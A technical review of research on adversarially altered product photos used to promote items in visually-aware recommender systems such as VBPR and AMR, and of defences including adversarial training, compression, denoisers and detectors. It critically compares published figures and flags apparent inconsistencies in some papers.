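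Neither Schlarmann and colleagues nor Croce and colleagues tested a recommender with learned user weights. Their closest test used LLaVA, a language model that describes pictures from CLIP's features through connections learned in training. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced its encoder with the FARE version without retraining the rest. Under attack, LLaVA's score on a standard captioning scale fell from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original encoder, and from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE. Protection therefore carried over to a system with learned weights, but the attack still reduced the score with FARE by 60%.

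Schlarmann and colleagues tested the same hardened encoder, FARE, against a more exact attack, which tried to make LLaVA produce one of six chosen sentences, with 25 pictures for each. At a budget of 4, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none with FARE. An attacker who needs one exact output has far fewer ways to succeed than one who only wants to disrupt the output.

That difference may also help explain why the recommender experiments disagree. Komal's attacker had to get an item into the top three recommendations beside one particular product, which is nearly as specific a goal as producing a chosen sentence. A seller attacking VBPR can gain by entering any of thousands of lists, and some of those may be easy to enter.

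## Attacks aimed at the ranking, and a ranker trained against altered features

Liu and Larson's attacks aim to raise a product's rank rather than make a classifier mislabel its image. On Amazon men's clothing, the strongest attack put new products into the top-five lists of 27% of VBPR's users, up from 0.2%. The same attack reached 75% of users on AMR, a variant of VBPR whose training is meant to help it withstand altered features.

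### New items among strong competitors

In their two-stage set-up, Liu and Larson add each new item to 1,000 candidates already selected to suit the user. They also add a product the user chose, which they had held back from training. A visually aware ranker then orders them all.

An item placed at random among these 1,002 would reach the top five for 0.5% of users, a hit ratio of 0.005. New items with their original photos did worse against such strong competition, with hit ratios of 0.0003 to 0.0022 depending on the ranker and the data. The held-back purchases had hit ratios between 0.019 and 0.034.

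The two data sets are much sparser than those in the Bari study of hardened extractors. Amazon men's clothing has 110,636 items and Tradesy has 326,393, both with about two recorded interactions per item.

Liu and Larson attacked three rankers. AlexRank takes features from AlexNet, an older image network, and scores an item higher the closer its features are to those of the user's past purchases. The version of VBPR they attacked has 100 visual dimensions. DVBPR's score is the product of a user vector and the output of its own image network.

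### An insider, an expert and a photo editor

The insider attack assumes someone inside the company who can read the trained user vectors. Against VBPR, this attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to photo $X_i$ that gives the highest total score over all users:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{u}\theta_u^{\top}\mathbf{E}\,\Phi(X_i+\delta)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the feature extractor. The sum is linear in the user vectors, so the attack depends only on their average. It moves the photo towards what the average user likes and gives no extra weight to users whose lists the item is close to entering. For DVBPR, Liu and Larson instead maximise the sum of the exponentials of the scores. This gives more weight to users who already score the item highly, so it probably better approximates the number of lists the item enters.

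The expert attack needs only the feature extractor and a popular product to copy, the "hook". The attacker moves the new photo's features towards the hook's:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert\Phi(X_i+\delta)-\Phi(X_{\text{hook}})\rVert_2$$

The hooks were the items with the most interactions in each data set: Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon and a grey coat on Tradesy. Even a perfect copy of the hook's features would not make the new item as popular as the hook, because VBPR stores much of a product's sales record in its item bias and latent factors, which an attacker can't change through the photo. At best, the new item gets the score that the hook would get if the shop had just listed it.

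The semantic attack requires no access to any model. The seller pastes a small picture of the hook beside the product and adds a line of text such as "match your jeans". The image can be sharp, and shoppers still see what they are buying. A seller could also photograph a person wearing both items. Liu and Larson created an example of this more natural version but did not test it on their 1,000 new items, because each picture takes too long to make.

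### How far the new items rose

The table gives the share of users who had the new item in their top five, averaged over the 1,000 items. The insider and the expert could change each pixel value by up to 32.

| Data set | Ranker | Original photo | Insider | Expert | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon men's clothing | AlexRank | 0.0011 | 0.8296 | 0.0036 | 0.0017 |
| | VBPR | 0.0017 | 0.2678 | 0.0150 | 0.0027 |
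| | DVBPR | 0.0010 | 0.7211 | 0.0646 | 0.0181 |
| Tradesy | AlexRank | 0.0003 | 0.9399 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| | VBPR | 0.0022 | 0.0783 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| | DVBPR | 0.0011 | 0.2711 | 0.0384 | 0.0005 |

For VBPR on Amazon, these ratios mean that the average new item appeared in about 58 users' lists before the attack, and in 9,170 with an insider's help, 514 with an expert's and 92 with an edited picture. Liu and Larson treat the insider attack as an upper bound on the damage, since few sellers could get the user vectors. The realistic threats are the expert, who succeeded in five of the six cases, and the photo editor, who succeeded in four.

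The choice of hook matters a great deal. Liu and Larson point out that the grey coat itself had a rather low hit ratio on Tradesy, so other items had little to gain by resembling it.

AlexRank was the easiest target for the insider and one of the hardest for the expert, probably because of its scoring formula. The sum of a photo's squared distances to all users' purchases falls as the photo gets closer to the average of those purchases' features, so the insider moves the photo towards that average. If features were scattered at random, the squared distance from a typical purchase to the average would be only half that to another real product. An altered photo near the average could then beat genuine products for most users at once, whereas the expert only copies one real product. Komal's attacker could not use this approach because it had to get close to one particular garment.

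This explanation doesn't account for everything. On Amazon, the insider and the expert raised AlexRank's average score by almost the same amount, 16.1 and 15.9, yet the insider's hit ratio was 230 times higher. The difference was smaller for VBPR, where the average rises were 3.27 and 3.16 and the insider's hit ratio was about 18 times higher (0.268 against 0.015). Judged by prediction shift alone, the two attacks would seem equally dangerous.

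The result for VBPR on Tradesy is also odd. The insider's objective, as printed, is the average score multiplied by the number of users, so a successful optimisation has to raise the average. But the average fell by 0.79, while the hit ratio rose from 0.002 to 0.078. The experiment may have used DVBPR's exponential objective for VBPR too, though the paper doesn't say so. That objective can increase when the keenest users' scores rise, even if the average falls.

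Other products lost little. With VBPR on Amazon, the hit ratio of users' held-back purchases fell from 0.0191 to 0.0190 under the insider attack. The largest fall for any ranker was AlexRank's, from 0.0187 to 0.0140. Liu and Larson altered one item at a time, so the attack could push at most one product off each list. Many sellers attacking at once would do more harm.

### Smaller changes, and attacks on the label

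Liu and Larson repeated the attacks on 100 items with smaller budgets. These are the top-five hit ratios on Amazon men's clothing.

| Ranker | Attack | Original photo | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexRank | Insider | 0.0023 | 0.7856 | 0.8180 | 0.8258 | 0.8297 |
| | Expert | 0.0023 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| VBPR | Insider | 0.0018 | 0.2932 | 0.3159 | 0.3498 | 0.3599 |
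| | Expert | 0.0018 | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0135 | 0.0167 |
| DVBPR | Insider | 0.0007 | 0.0049 | 0.0391 | 0.3706 | 0.7039 |
| | Expert | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 0.0088 | 0.0313 | 0.0554 |

Against VBPR, an insider limited to a budget of 4 kept more than four-fifths of the effect, while an expert with the same limit did slightly worse than with the original photo. The alarming results at small budgets therefore require inside access. An outside seller would have to alter the photo more visibly, at least with this hook.

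Liu and Larson also found signs that rankers with fewer visual dimensions are easier to attack. Their main results use 100 dimensions, but He and McAuley suggested about 20 for VBPR, so a shop that uses about 20 could be more vulnerable than those results indicate.

They also compared their attacks with the label-aimed ones of Di Noia and colleagues, using FGSM and 20-step PGD to push photos towards the most popular class (T-shirts on Amazon, suits on Tradesy). They conclude that attacks on the ranking are the greater threat. The results support this for the insider in all six combinations of ranker and data set, but much less clearly for the expert, who beat the better of the two label-aimed attacks in only three. On Tradesy, FGSM raised VBPR's hit ratio by 0.018, compared with 0.003 for the expert. Two of the expert's three wins were against DVBPR, where the comparison is uneven because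 the label-aimed images were made using AlexNet rather than DVBPR's own network.

### Training the ranker instead of the image network

AMR puts the defence in the ranker and leaves the image network unchanged. Tang and colleagues thought a tiny change to a photo could disrupt a ranking in two ways. The image network could turn it into a large change in the features, or the ranker could turn a small change in the features into a large change in the score. AMR addresses the second.

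Altering pixels during training would have covered both, but Tang and colleagues altered the feature vectors instead. They rejected altering pixels because the image network would have to be trained along with the ranker, and purchase data are too sparse to train so many parameters without overfitting. Every training step would also need a backward pass through the whole network.

AMR's score is a slight simplification of VBPR's, with a single vector $\gamma_u$ per user for both behaviour and looks:

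$$\hat{x}_{u,i}=\gamma_u^{\top}(\gamma_i+\mathbf{E}f_i)$$

During training, an imaginary adversary adds a change $\Delta_i$ to each feature vector. The ranker minimises the usual BPR loss plus the loss after the worst such change:

$$\min_{\Theta}\;\max_{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\; L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta,\Delta)$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is a straight-line distance in feature space, so it can't be compared with a pixel budget. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the altered features count.

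The inner problem has a simple answer for one comparison between a chosen item $i$ and an unchosen item $j$. The score is linear in the features, so the worst change moves the chosen item by $\epsilon$ against the user's visual weights $w_u=\mathbf{E}^{\top}\gamma_u$ and the other item by $\epsilon$ along them. With $d$ for the chosen item's lead, the loss for that comparison becomes

$$-\ln\sigma(d)-\lambda\ln\sigma\big(d-2\epsilon\lVert w_u\rVert\big)$$

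The ranker does well on the second term only if the chosen item's score exceeds the other item's by clearly more than $2\epsilon\lVert w_u\rVert$. AMR therefore rewards a large gap relative to the length of the visual weights, and this ratio determines whether an item with an altered photo can enter a list. That makes AMR a more direct way to protect a ranking than adversarial training on class labels.

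Tang and colleagues fully train VBPR first and then continue training it with the new objective, because adding the adversary while the ranker is still poor only slows training. Each pass through the data with the new objective takes about three times as long as in VBPR.

### What the original tests measured

Tang and colleagues used ResNet-50 features for two data sets, a sample of Pinterest with 4,998 images and Amazon women's clothing with 299,555 items. They held back one interaction per user and checked whether the item in it ranked in the top ten against 999 others. AMR raised this hit ratio from 0.183 to 0.203 on Pinterest and from 0.175 to 0.186 on Amazon. On Pinterest, the gain was 74% for images with no interactions in training and 6.2% for the rest.

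They measured robustness by adding worst-case changes at test time. The table shows the loss in NDCG@10, an accuracy measure that gives more credit for relevant items ranked nearer the top.

| Size of change ($\epsilon$) | Pinterest: VBPR | Pinterest: AMR | Amazon: VBPR | Amazon: AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −4.2% | −2.6% | −8.7% | −1.4% |
| 0.1 | −11.9% | −6.2% | −30.4% | −5.3% |
| 0.2 | −31.8% | −18.4% | −67.7% | −20.2% |

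AMR clearly lost less. But the sizes of the changes and the description of the method indicate that Tang and colleagues altered the feature vectors, as in training, although they write of adding changes "to the original image". The adversary also tried to worsen the recommendations in general, whereas a seller wants one product to rank higher for as many people as possible. The table therefore shows that AMR resists the kind of changes it was trained on, but doesn't show whether it resists altered photos.

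### AMR under the three attacks

Liu and Larson supplied the missing test. The table compares top-five hit ratios for AMR and ordinary VBPR.

| Item and photo | Amazon: VBPR | Amazon: AMR | Tradesy: VBPR | Tradesy: AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back purchase, no attack | 0.0191 | 0.0289 | 0.0241 | 0.0381 |
| New item, original photo | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |
| New item, insider | 0.2678 | 0.7476 | 0.0783 | 0.2858 |
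| New item, expert | 0.0150 | 0.0185 | 0.0048 | 0.0039 |
| New item, semantic | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0048 | 0.0047 |

AMR made better recommendations than VBPR but was about three times as easy for an insider to exploit. Liu and Larson conclude only that AMR is vulnerable. The comparison with VBPR is inferred from their tables and rests on one trained model per data set. Against the expert attack, AMR did slightly worse than VBPR on Amazon and slightly better on Tradesy. The semantic attack failed against AMR on Amazon, where the edited photo did worse than the original, but on Tradesy it worked about as well as it had against VBPR.

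It isn't clear why AMR helped the insider so much. A ranker that learns more from photos may give an attacker more to work with, but then new items with honest photos should also have done better under AMR, and they did not. Another possible explanation is that AMR learns its margins by comparing products with purchase records, and new items never appear in those comparisons.

Liu and Larson's version of AMR may also differ from the original. Their equations describe an adversary that changes the ranker's parameters, not the feature vectors, and their paper does not give the size of the change. If the code follows the equations, they tested a method similar to AMR, and its failure is weaker evidence against Tang and colleagues' method.

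### A small change in pixels, a large change in features

Even a faithful AMR may not protect against altered photos, because its training covers feature changes only up to $\epsilon$ and does not limit how far a permitted change in pixels can move the features. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their training cannot improve the feature vector itself.

Suppose a user's visual weights have length 2, AMR has trained with $\epsilon=0.1$, and a sandal scores 0.5 higher than a rival. The adversary used in training can change each item's score by at most $0.1\times2=0.2$. Lowering the sandal's score and raising the rival's closes the gap by at most 0.4, so the sandal stays ahead. But if a seller can alter the rival's photo so that its features move by 1.0 in the direction of the user's weights, the rival's score rises by 2.0, well past the sandal's.

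The published figures suggest that image attacks can move features much further than AMR trained for. AMR recommended best when trained with feature shifts of $\epsilon=0.1$ on Pinterest and $\epsilon=1$ on Amazon. In the Bari study, which also used ResNet-50, attacks on the ordinary extractor with pixel budgets of 4 and 8 moved feature vectors by between about 5 and 17. If the two groups' features are on the same scale, that is 5 to 170 times what AMR trained for. However, a shift of 17 in a random direction changes a score only about as much as a shift of 0.4 along the weights. AMR could therefore still withstand some poorly aimed attacks, but an insider can aim the shift along the weights.

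Raising $\epsilon$ to match does not solve the problem, because accuracy drops quickly once $\epsilon$ exceeds its best value, as Tang and colleagues found. A later review, *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), also describes the strength of the noise as hard to control during training. Hardening the image network could instead shrink the feature shift until it fits within AMR's $\epsilon$, but the Bari group saw no added protection when they combined hardening with AMR.

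*Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranker-side defence outside shopping, using short videos that nobody had watched yet and a system that ranks them by cover, title and frames. Visible edits such as captions and hashtags raised a video by 29.2 percentile points in the rankings of users it was not meant for. AMR with $\epsilon=0.1$ cut the gain to 2.4 points but also cut NDCG@10 by 36%. Against edits with keywords and fonts kept out of the main experiment, the gain was 18.9 points with AMR and 17.9 without any defence, so the 2.4 figure probably makes AMR look safer than it was.

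### Better recommendations, and more popular ones

It was reasonable to test AMR against altered photos. Tang and colleagues open with an example in which faint changes to photos upset VBPR's ranking, and they present AMR as a remedy for that weakness as well as a more accurate recommender. Liu and Larson say that AMR's main purpose was to improve recommendations, and it did so in their experiment too, but this only partly defends the original claims.

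The gain in accuracy also has a drawback that hit ratios don't measure. Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*, analysed APR, an earlier method in which the adversary changes the user and item vectors of a ranker that doesn't use photos. They found that APR shifts recommendations towards already popular products.

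This happens because BPR draws the chosen item in each comparison from recorded purchases, where popular products appear often, but draws the unchosen item uniformly at random. In the Amazon data, the most popular fifth of the products accounted for 57% of interactions. Training therefore pushed the score of one of these products up in 57% of comparisons, but down in only about 20%.

In ordinary BPR training, the imbalance soon has little effect. The size of each push is $1-\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the chosen item's lead, so it approaches zero as the lead grows. On the Amazon data, it was below 0.01 for more than 85% of comparisons after a few passes. In APR, the adversary keeps reducing the lead, so the pushes stay large and popular products keep rising for as long as training lasts. After 100 further passes with APR, fewer than 10% of the adversarial pushes were below 0.1.

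| Measure, top-50 lists on Amazon | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.2077 | 0.2130 |
| Share of products that appear in any list | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| Average popularity of recommended products | 106.6 | 131.3 |
| Places per list for the less popular 80% | 17.7 | 14.1 |

Recall rose by 2.6%, but the less popular four-fifths of the catalogue lost a fifth of their places. On a film data set with much denser records, these items lost only 1.7% of their places, which suggests that the harm is greatest for shops with sparse records. The group extended the analysis in *A Formal Analysis of Recommendation Quality of Adversarially-trained Recommenders* (2021) and in a chapter of Merra's thesis.

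These experiments did not include AMR or any photos. AMR draws its comparisons in the same way and adds the same kind of adversarial term, so the mechanism probably applies to it, at least for products with sales records. The result could differ for new items, since AMR helped them most on Pinterest. AMR's mixed results under the expert attack give no clear sign that an expert gains by copying a popular product, as might be expected if the ranker favoured such products.

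### Compression, and the defence nobody tried

The other defences that Liu and Larson tested change the photo before it reaches the extractor. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and reducing the bit depth rounds each pixel value to one of fewer levels. Both can remove small alterations. Liu and Larson applied each at increasing strength to the 100 altered photos to find the strength at which the item's hit ratio fell back to that of a new item with an unaltered photo.

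Against the insider attack, neither method restored AlexRank or VBPR at any strength, and DVBPR recovered in only one case, on Tradesy. The expert attack was easier to undo, and VBPR recovered on both data sets. However, mild settings did not reliably bring recovery, and the strongest settings leave little of the product visible. The criterion for recovery was strict, since a defence that removed nine-tenths of the attack's gain would still count as a failure. But only the altered photos were compressed. A shop would have to compress its whole catalogue, and the ranker would lose detail about every product.

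This test did not include the semantic attack. An inset of a pair of jeans is ordinary image content, so compression strong enough to obscure it would also obscure the product.

Heavier processing can weaken pixel attacks much more. Wang and colleagues passed videos through a simulated upload channel with video encoding, rescaling, cropping and JPEG. A pixel attack by someone with full knowledge of the model put videos into the top 500 for 91.5% of the targeted users before this processing and 0.6% after it. A photo marketplace might get some of this benefit from its normal image handling. But an attacker who knew the processing steps could optimise the picture so that the attack still worked after them, so the 0.6% figure does not measure how well compression would work once sellers had adapted to it.

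None of the defences in Liu and Larson's paper was an adversarially trained extractor, so AMR's failure is no evidence against hardening the image network. The Bari experiments did harden it, but they used only attacks aimed at the label. Liu and Larson's results at smaller pixel budgets give a rough idea of how much hardening would have to achieve. Cutting the budget from 32 to 4 reduced the insider's hit ratio against VBPR by less than a fifth, so an extractor that only cut the effect of each pixel change to an eighth would barely weaken an insider's attack. The same reduction would have been enough to stop the expert.

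## Cleaning and screening images before features are extracted

Compression removes fine detail from a photo whether or not an attacker put it there. A denoiser is a network that learns to remove only the attacker's changes. The shop runs every uploaded photo through it before extracting features. Two research groups have built denoisers for VBPR, and both report that theirs removed much of the attackers' gains. But in both studies, the attackers made their photos without taking the denoiser into account.

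### Subtracting the attack from the photo

In *Denoise to Protect*, Merra, Anelli and colleagues (2023) built their Adversarial Image Denoiser around a U-Net that Liao and colleagues had designed to protect image classifiers. A U-Net compresses an image in stages and then rebuilds it, with links between matching stages that carry fine detail across.

When a seller uploads a photo, the U-Net estimates how much the attacker changed each pixel value. The denoiser subtracts that estimate from the photo, ResNet-50 extracts features from the result, and VBPR uses those features to score the item as usual.

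The simplest way to train a denoiser is to compare the cleaned photo with the original pixel by pixel. But even a faint trace of the attack can grow as it passes through the extractor's layers. Merra and colleagues therefore compare the outputs of the extractor and the ranker, and minimise

$$\lVert \tilde f - f\rVert_1 + \eta\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\big(s_u(\tilde f)-s_u(f)\big)^2$$

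Here $f$ is the original photo's feature vector, $\tilde f$ is the cleaned photo's, and $s_u$ is the item's score for user $u$. $\eta$ is the weight on the second term.

The first term pulls all 2,048 features back towards their original values, so it also corrects movement that leaves the class scores unchanged. The second term restores the item's scores. In VBPR, the score error for one user is $w_u^{\top}(\tilde f-f)$, where $w_u$ holds the user's visual weights, so feature errors matter most where those weights are large. An error of 0.1 in one feature adds 0.09 to the second term if every user gives that feature a weight of 3, but only 0.0001 if every user gives it a weight of 0.1.

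The second term is an average over all users, so it can stay small even when an attack succeeds on a small group. Suppose that after cleaning, an item's score is still too high by 1 for 100 of the 16,278 users in the Amazon Men data, and correct for everyone else. The second term is then about 0.006, but the item may have entered 100 more recommendation lists.

Merra and colleagues trained the denoiser for 50 passes with the first term alone, then for another 50 with both. This training doesn't change the extractor or the ranker, so a shop could add the denoiser to a system it already runs. If the shop later retrains its ranker, it would probably need to retrain the denoiser too, because the second term depends on the ranker's weights.

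They altered the photos of 200 randomly chosen items in each data set. They used 80% of these items for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so the results for each data set are based on about 20 items.

### Smaller changes in scores

The three data sets were Amazon Boys & Girls (1,425 users and 4,507 items), Amazon Men (16,278 users and 31,750 items) and Pinterest (30,375 users and 19,976 items). The two attacks were Liu and Larson's insider attack and the sign attack from *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2020). Both use the extractor and the ranker to raise the item's predicted scores, but the sign attack uses only the direction in which each pixel value affects the score.

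The table gives the prediction shift at a budget of 4, with one attack step.

| Data set | Attack | VBPR | AMR | VBPR with denoiser | AMR with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Boys & Girls | Insider | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | Sign | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Amazon Men | Insider | 2.22 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| | Sign | 2.24 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Pinterest | Insider | 1.91 | 1.31 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
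| | Sign | 1.89 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

On Amazon Men, the denoiser cut the insider's effect on VBPR by 75%, while AMR did not reduce it. The denoiser did worse against the sign attack, removing 55% of its effect on Amazon Men and only 31% on Amazon Boys & Girls. VBPR and AMR scores may be on different scales, so it is fairest to compare each ranker with and without the denoiser.

One step at a budget of 4 is a weak attack. Merra and colleagues also tried budgets of up to 16 and up to eight steps. On Amazon Boys & Girls, the shift rose above 3 for undefended VBPR but stayed below 1 with the denoiser. They ran this test only with the insider attack, which they chose because it had the smallest shifts with the denoiser in place. The published plots therefore don't show how well the denoiser works against a strong sign attack.

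### When a ratio hides what happened

To measure the effect on recommendation lists, Merra and colleagues introduced a ratio called ranking robustness. It starts from the relative change in the attacked items' hit ratio $H$ for top-$K$ lists:

$$\Delta=\frac{H_{\text{after}}-H_{\text{before}}}{H_{\text{before}}},\qquad \text{RR}@K=\left|\frac{\Delta_{\text{with defence}}}{\Delta_{\text{without defence}}}\right|$$

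A value near 0 is supposed to mean that the defence stopped the attack, a value of 1 that it made no difference, and a value far above 1 that it made things much worse.

Under the sign attack on Pinterest, the ratio was 11.90 for AMR and 3.33 for the denoiser. The attack raised the hit ratio by only 5.4% in undefended VBPR, so any sizeable change with a defence gives a large ratio. The formula also takes the absolute value of the change, so a large ratio does not necessarily mean that the defence backfired. Merra's thesis reports that the hit ratio fell by 18.1% with the denoiser, which means the attacked items lost exposure. Combining the denoiser with AMR gave a similar ratio, 3.58, but the hit ratio rose by 19.5%.

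Merra and colleagues point out that the ratio exceeded 1 only where the undefended attack was weak. But small ratios can also be misleading, as the changes in the top-50 hit ratio show.

| Data set | Attack | VBPR | AMR | VBPR with denoiser | AMR with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Boys & Girls | Insider | +97% | −50% | +15% | −25% |
| | Sign | +274% | −81% | +188% | −57% |
| Amazon Men | Insider | +187% | +80% | −17% | +21% |
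| | Sign | +169% | +82% | +13% | +43% |
| Pinterest | Insider | +21% | +67% | −23% | +1% |
| | Sign | +5% | +65% | −18% | +19% |

Under the sign attack on AMR on Amazon Boys & Girls, the attacked items lost 81% of their exposure, even though their average score rose by 1.33. The attack's ratio of 0.30 could be misread as AMR blocking 70% of it. The denoiser's weakest result is on the same data set, where the sign attack still nearly tripled the items' exposure in VBPR.

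Two entries in the table correct an apparent error in the thesis. For AMR on Amazon Men, the thesis gives changes of 79.85 and 81.69, which would mean rises of about 8,000%. The ratios in the 2023 paper match changes of 0.80 and 0.82. The error gives the denoiser combined with AMR ratios of 0.003 and 0.005 in the thesis, which makes it look almost perfect. The corrected ratios are about 0.27 and 0.53.

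### The cost for honest photos

A shop can't tell in advance which photos a seller has altered, so it has to clean all of them. Merra writes that the denoiser lowers accuracy on unaltered photos by about 2–3% on average, but the loss in his own table averages about 6% across both rankers, all three data sets and four accuracy figures for each.

Most of this loss comes from VBPR on Pinterest, where recall at 20 fell by 19.8%. Merra suggests that Pinterest's pictures are harder to clean than product photos on a white background. On Amazon Men, VBPR's recall at 20 fell by 3.5%. The 12.5% fall on Amazon Boys & Girls amounts to only six fewer correct recommendations among 1,425 users (42 instead of 48).

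The training method may explain part of the harm. According to the published algorithm, the denoiser received only altered photos as input during training, so it never learned to leave unaltered photos unchanged.

### Attackers who know about the denoiser

According to the thesis, the researchers generated their attack images in advance, using gradients that passed through the ranker and the extractor but not the denoiser. The attacker therefore had full access to the recommender but didn't know that it would clean the photo.

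An attacker who has a copy of the denoiser could treat it as the first layers of the extractor and optimise the photo against both together. Other research suggests this is a real threat. In 2022, *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising* reported that existing denoisers failed against noise designed to defeat them, and proposed adversarial training for denoisers. *MIGA* (2025) describes an attack on four denoisers. Its distortions remain in the cleaned picture and affect the systems that use it. Neither paper tested an attack on a recommender, so neither shows how much of a seller's gain would survive cleaning. Merra and colleagues leave stronger attacks that might break the denoiser to future work.

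They also left out Liu and Larson's expert attacker, who copies a popular product's features, and sellers who visibly edit their photos. Merra did test one attack that was absent from the denoiser's training, in which the attacker tries to change the image's label. Without a defense, this attack raised VBPR's hit ratio only on Pinterest, by 83%. With the denoiser, the hit ratio fell by 14% instead, which is encouraging but only a single case.

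### A denoiser with a detector

In *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Yin, Liu and colleagues combine a denoiser with a detector that flags altered photos. They posted the first version in 2023 and published the journal article in September 2025.

Their denoiser works at full image size. It passes the photo through a series of residual blocks, which learn a correction to their input, and then through a transformer block that compares distant parts of the picture. The training loss penalises differences between the cleaned and original photos, both in their pixels and in three intermediate layers of ResNet-50. It also includes VBPR's ranking loss. At test time, an optional step shrinks the cleaned photo to a random size between 212 and 224 pixels across and pads it back to 224.

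The detector compares each photo with its cleaned copy, since cleaning should barely change an unaltered photo but noticeably change an altered one. A second ResNet-50 and a small network turn each picture into 128 numbers, and the detector flags the photo if the distance between the two sets exceeds 0.2. Yin and colleagues train the detector with a contrastive loss, which pulls the numbers for original and cleaned photos together and pushes those for altered photos away.

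The denoiser and the detector are meant to help each other. Removing the detector and its loss lowered the hit ratio for users' own purchases under a PGD attack on Amazon Men from 27.2% to 16.6%. Removing the comparison of ResNet-50's intermediate layers lowered it less, to 22.3%, and cut detection accuracy from 94.6% to 85.2%.

In the main tests, the attacker tried to disrupt recommendations in general rather than promote one item. The attack altered photos of products that users had bought and products they hadn't, to reverse their order in the rankings. Yin and colleagues measured how often each user's held-back purchase ranked in the top ten when mixed with 100 other items. Random guessing would put it there 9.9% of the time. The attack budget was 16.

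| Data set | Photos | VBPR | AMR | VBPR with denoiser | With random resizing too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | Unaltered | 42.6% | 42.7% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| | FGSM | 2.9% | 2.6% | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| | PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 27.2% |
| Amazon Fashion | Unaltered | 46.8% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 46.6% |
| | FGSM | 1.2% | 1.1% | 44.1% | 43.3% |
| | PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 26.5% |

The denoiser barely harmed recommendations based on unaltered photos, perhaps because Yin and colleagues trained it on such photos too. It also undid nearly all the damage from FGSM. But against PGD it left VBPR slightly worse than random guessing on both data sets, even though it had been trained on PGD images. Random resizing restored the hit ratio to about 60% of its normal level. Much of the protection against PGD therefore came from shifting the picture slightly after the attacker had fixed every pixel.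 An attacker who expects the resizing could optimise a photo so that the attack works at many sizes.

Yin and colleagues also report results for DVBPR, which trains its own image network. Every DVBPR figure is about 1.112 times the corresponding VBPR figure, for both data sets, all three kinds of photo and every defence. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this constant ratio, and the paper does not explain it, so the DVBPR results are not good evidence that the defence works for a second recommender.

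### How useful a flag would be

Yin and colleagues tested the detector on sets in which about half the photos were altered. The table gives the share of photos the detector classified correctly.

| Data set | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 | Budget 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | 88.3% | 94.6% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Amazon Fashion | 95.2% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

The detector was trained only on FGSM images at a budget of 16, but it also worked well at other budgets. It seems to recognise other attacks too, since its accuracy in the PGD test on Amazon Men was also 94.6%. It does not simply flag all noise. When Yin and colleagues added strong random noise to clean photos from Amazon Fashion, its accuracy was still 95.2%, compared with 72.1% for an adapted version of an earlier detector. Accuracy on both data sets was lowest at a budget of 8, the smallest they tested.

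In a real shop, far fewer than half of the uploads would be attacks. Suppose that one photo in 1,000 is altered and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both altered and unaltered photos. Among a million uploads, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 altered photos but also flag 49,950 unaltered ones, so about 98% of its flags would be false alarms. The shop could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would miss more attacks. It could also use flags only to trigger extra precautions, such as cleaning the photo more heavily or holding back a new item until it has some sales.

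Another weakness is that the detector relies on the denoiser. If the denoiser fails to remove an attack, the photo and its cleaned copy look alike, and the detector classifies the photo as not attacked. An attacker who gets past the denoiser may therefore get past the detector too. Yin and colleagues gave their attacker access to the recommender, the feature extractor and the purchase data, but not the defence, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

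### Promotion attacks on the second denoiser

Yin and colleagues also tested attacks that promote chosen items in VBPR on Amazon Men. The table gives the prediction shift without and with the defence.

| Attack | Budget 4 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1.24 → 0.02 | 7.13 → 0.32 |
| Expert | 1.19 → 0.02 | 8.03 → 0.30 |
| Label-aimed FGSM | 2.57 → 0.12 | 10.57 → 0.54 |
| Label-aimed PGD | 3.13 → 0.27 | 11.67 → 1.58 |

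The defence removed at least 86% of the shift in every case, and 98% for the insider and the expert at a budget of 4. The denoiser was trained on attacks that disrupt recommendations, so it seems to work against attackers with other goals too.

However, the insider attack in this test was probably too weak. It directly maximises the item's scores, so it should raise them at least as much as an attack aimed only at the label with the same budget. Yet at a budget of 4, label-aimed PGD raised scores about 2.5 times as much, so the insider attack evidently stopped far short of the best photo it could find. A better-optimised version might also keep more of its effect after cleaning.

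For these tests, Yin and colleagues reported only scores, not how many users' lists the attacked items entered, so a few users might still have seen them. They also didn't test Liu and Larson's edited photos, the sign attack or the Carlini–Wagner attack. Edited photos would be as hard for either denoiser to handle as they are for compression.

### Later cleaners and attacks

Newer methods clean pictures with generative models, which can produce realistic images. *Pre-Trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are Good Defenders Against Adversarial Attacks*, from 2025, proposes a method that needs no further training. It encodes the picture, keeps the information relevant to its class, and generates the remaining detail anew. This suits a classifier, but in a shop's recommender, the cleaned picture might still show a sandal but lose the buckle that makes one shopper want that pair.

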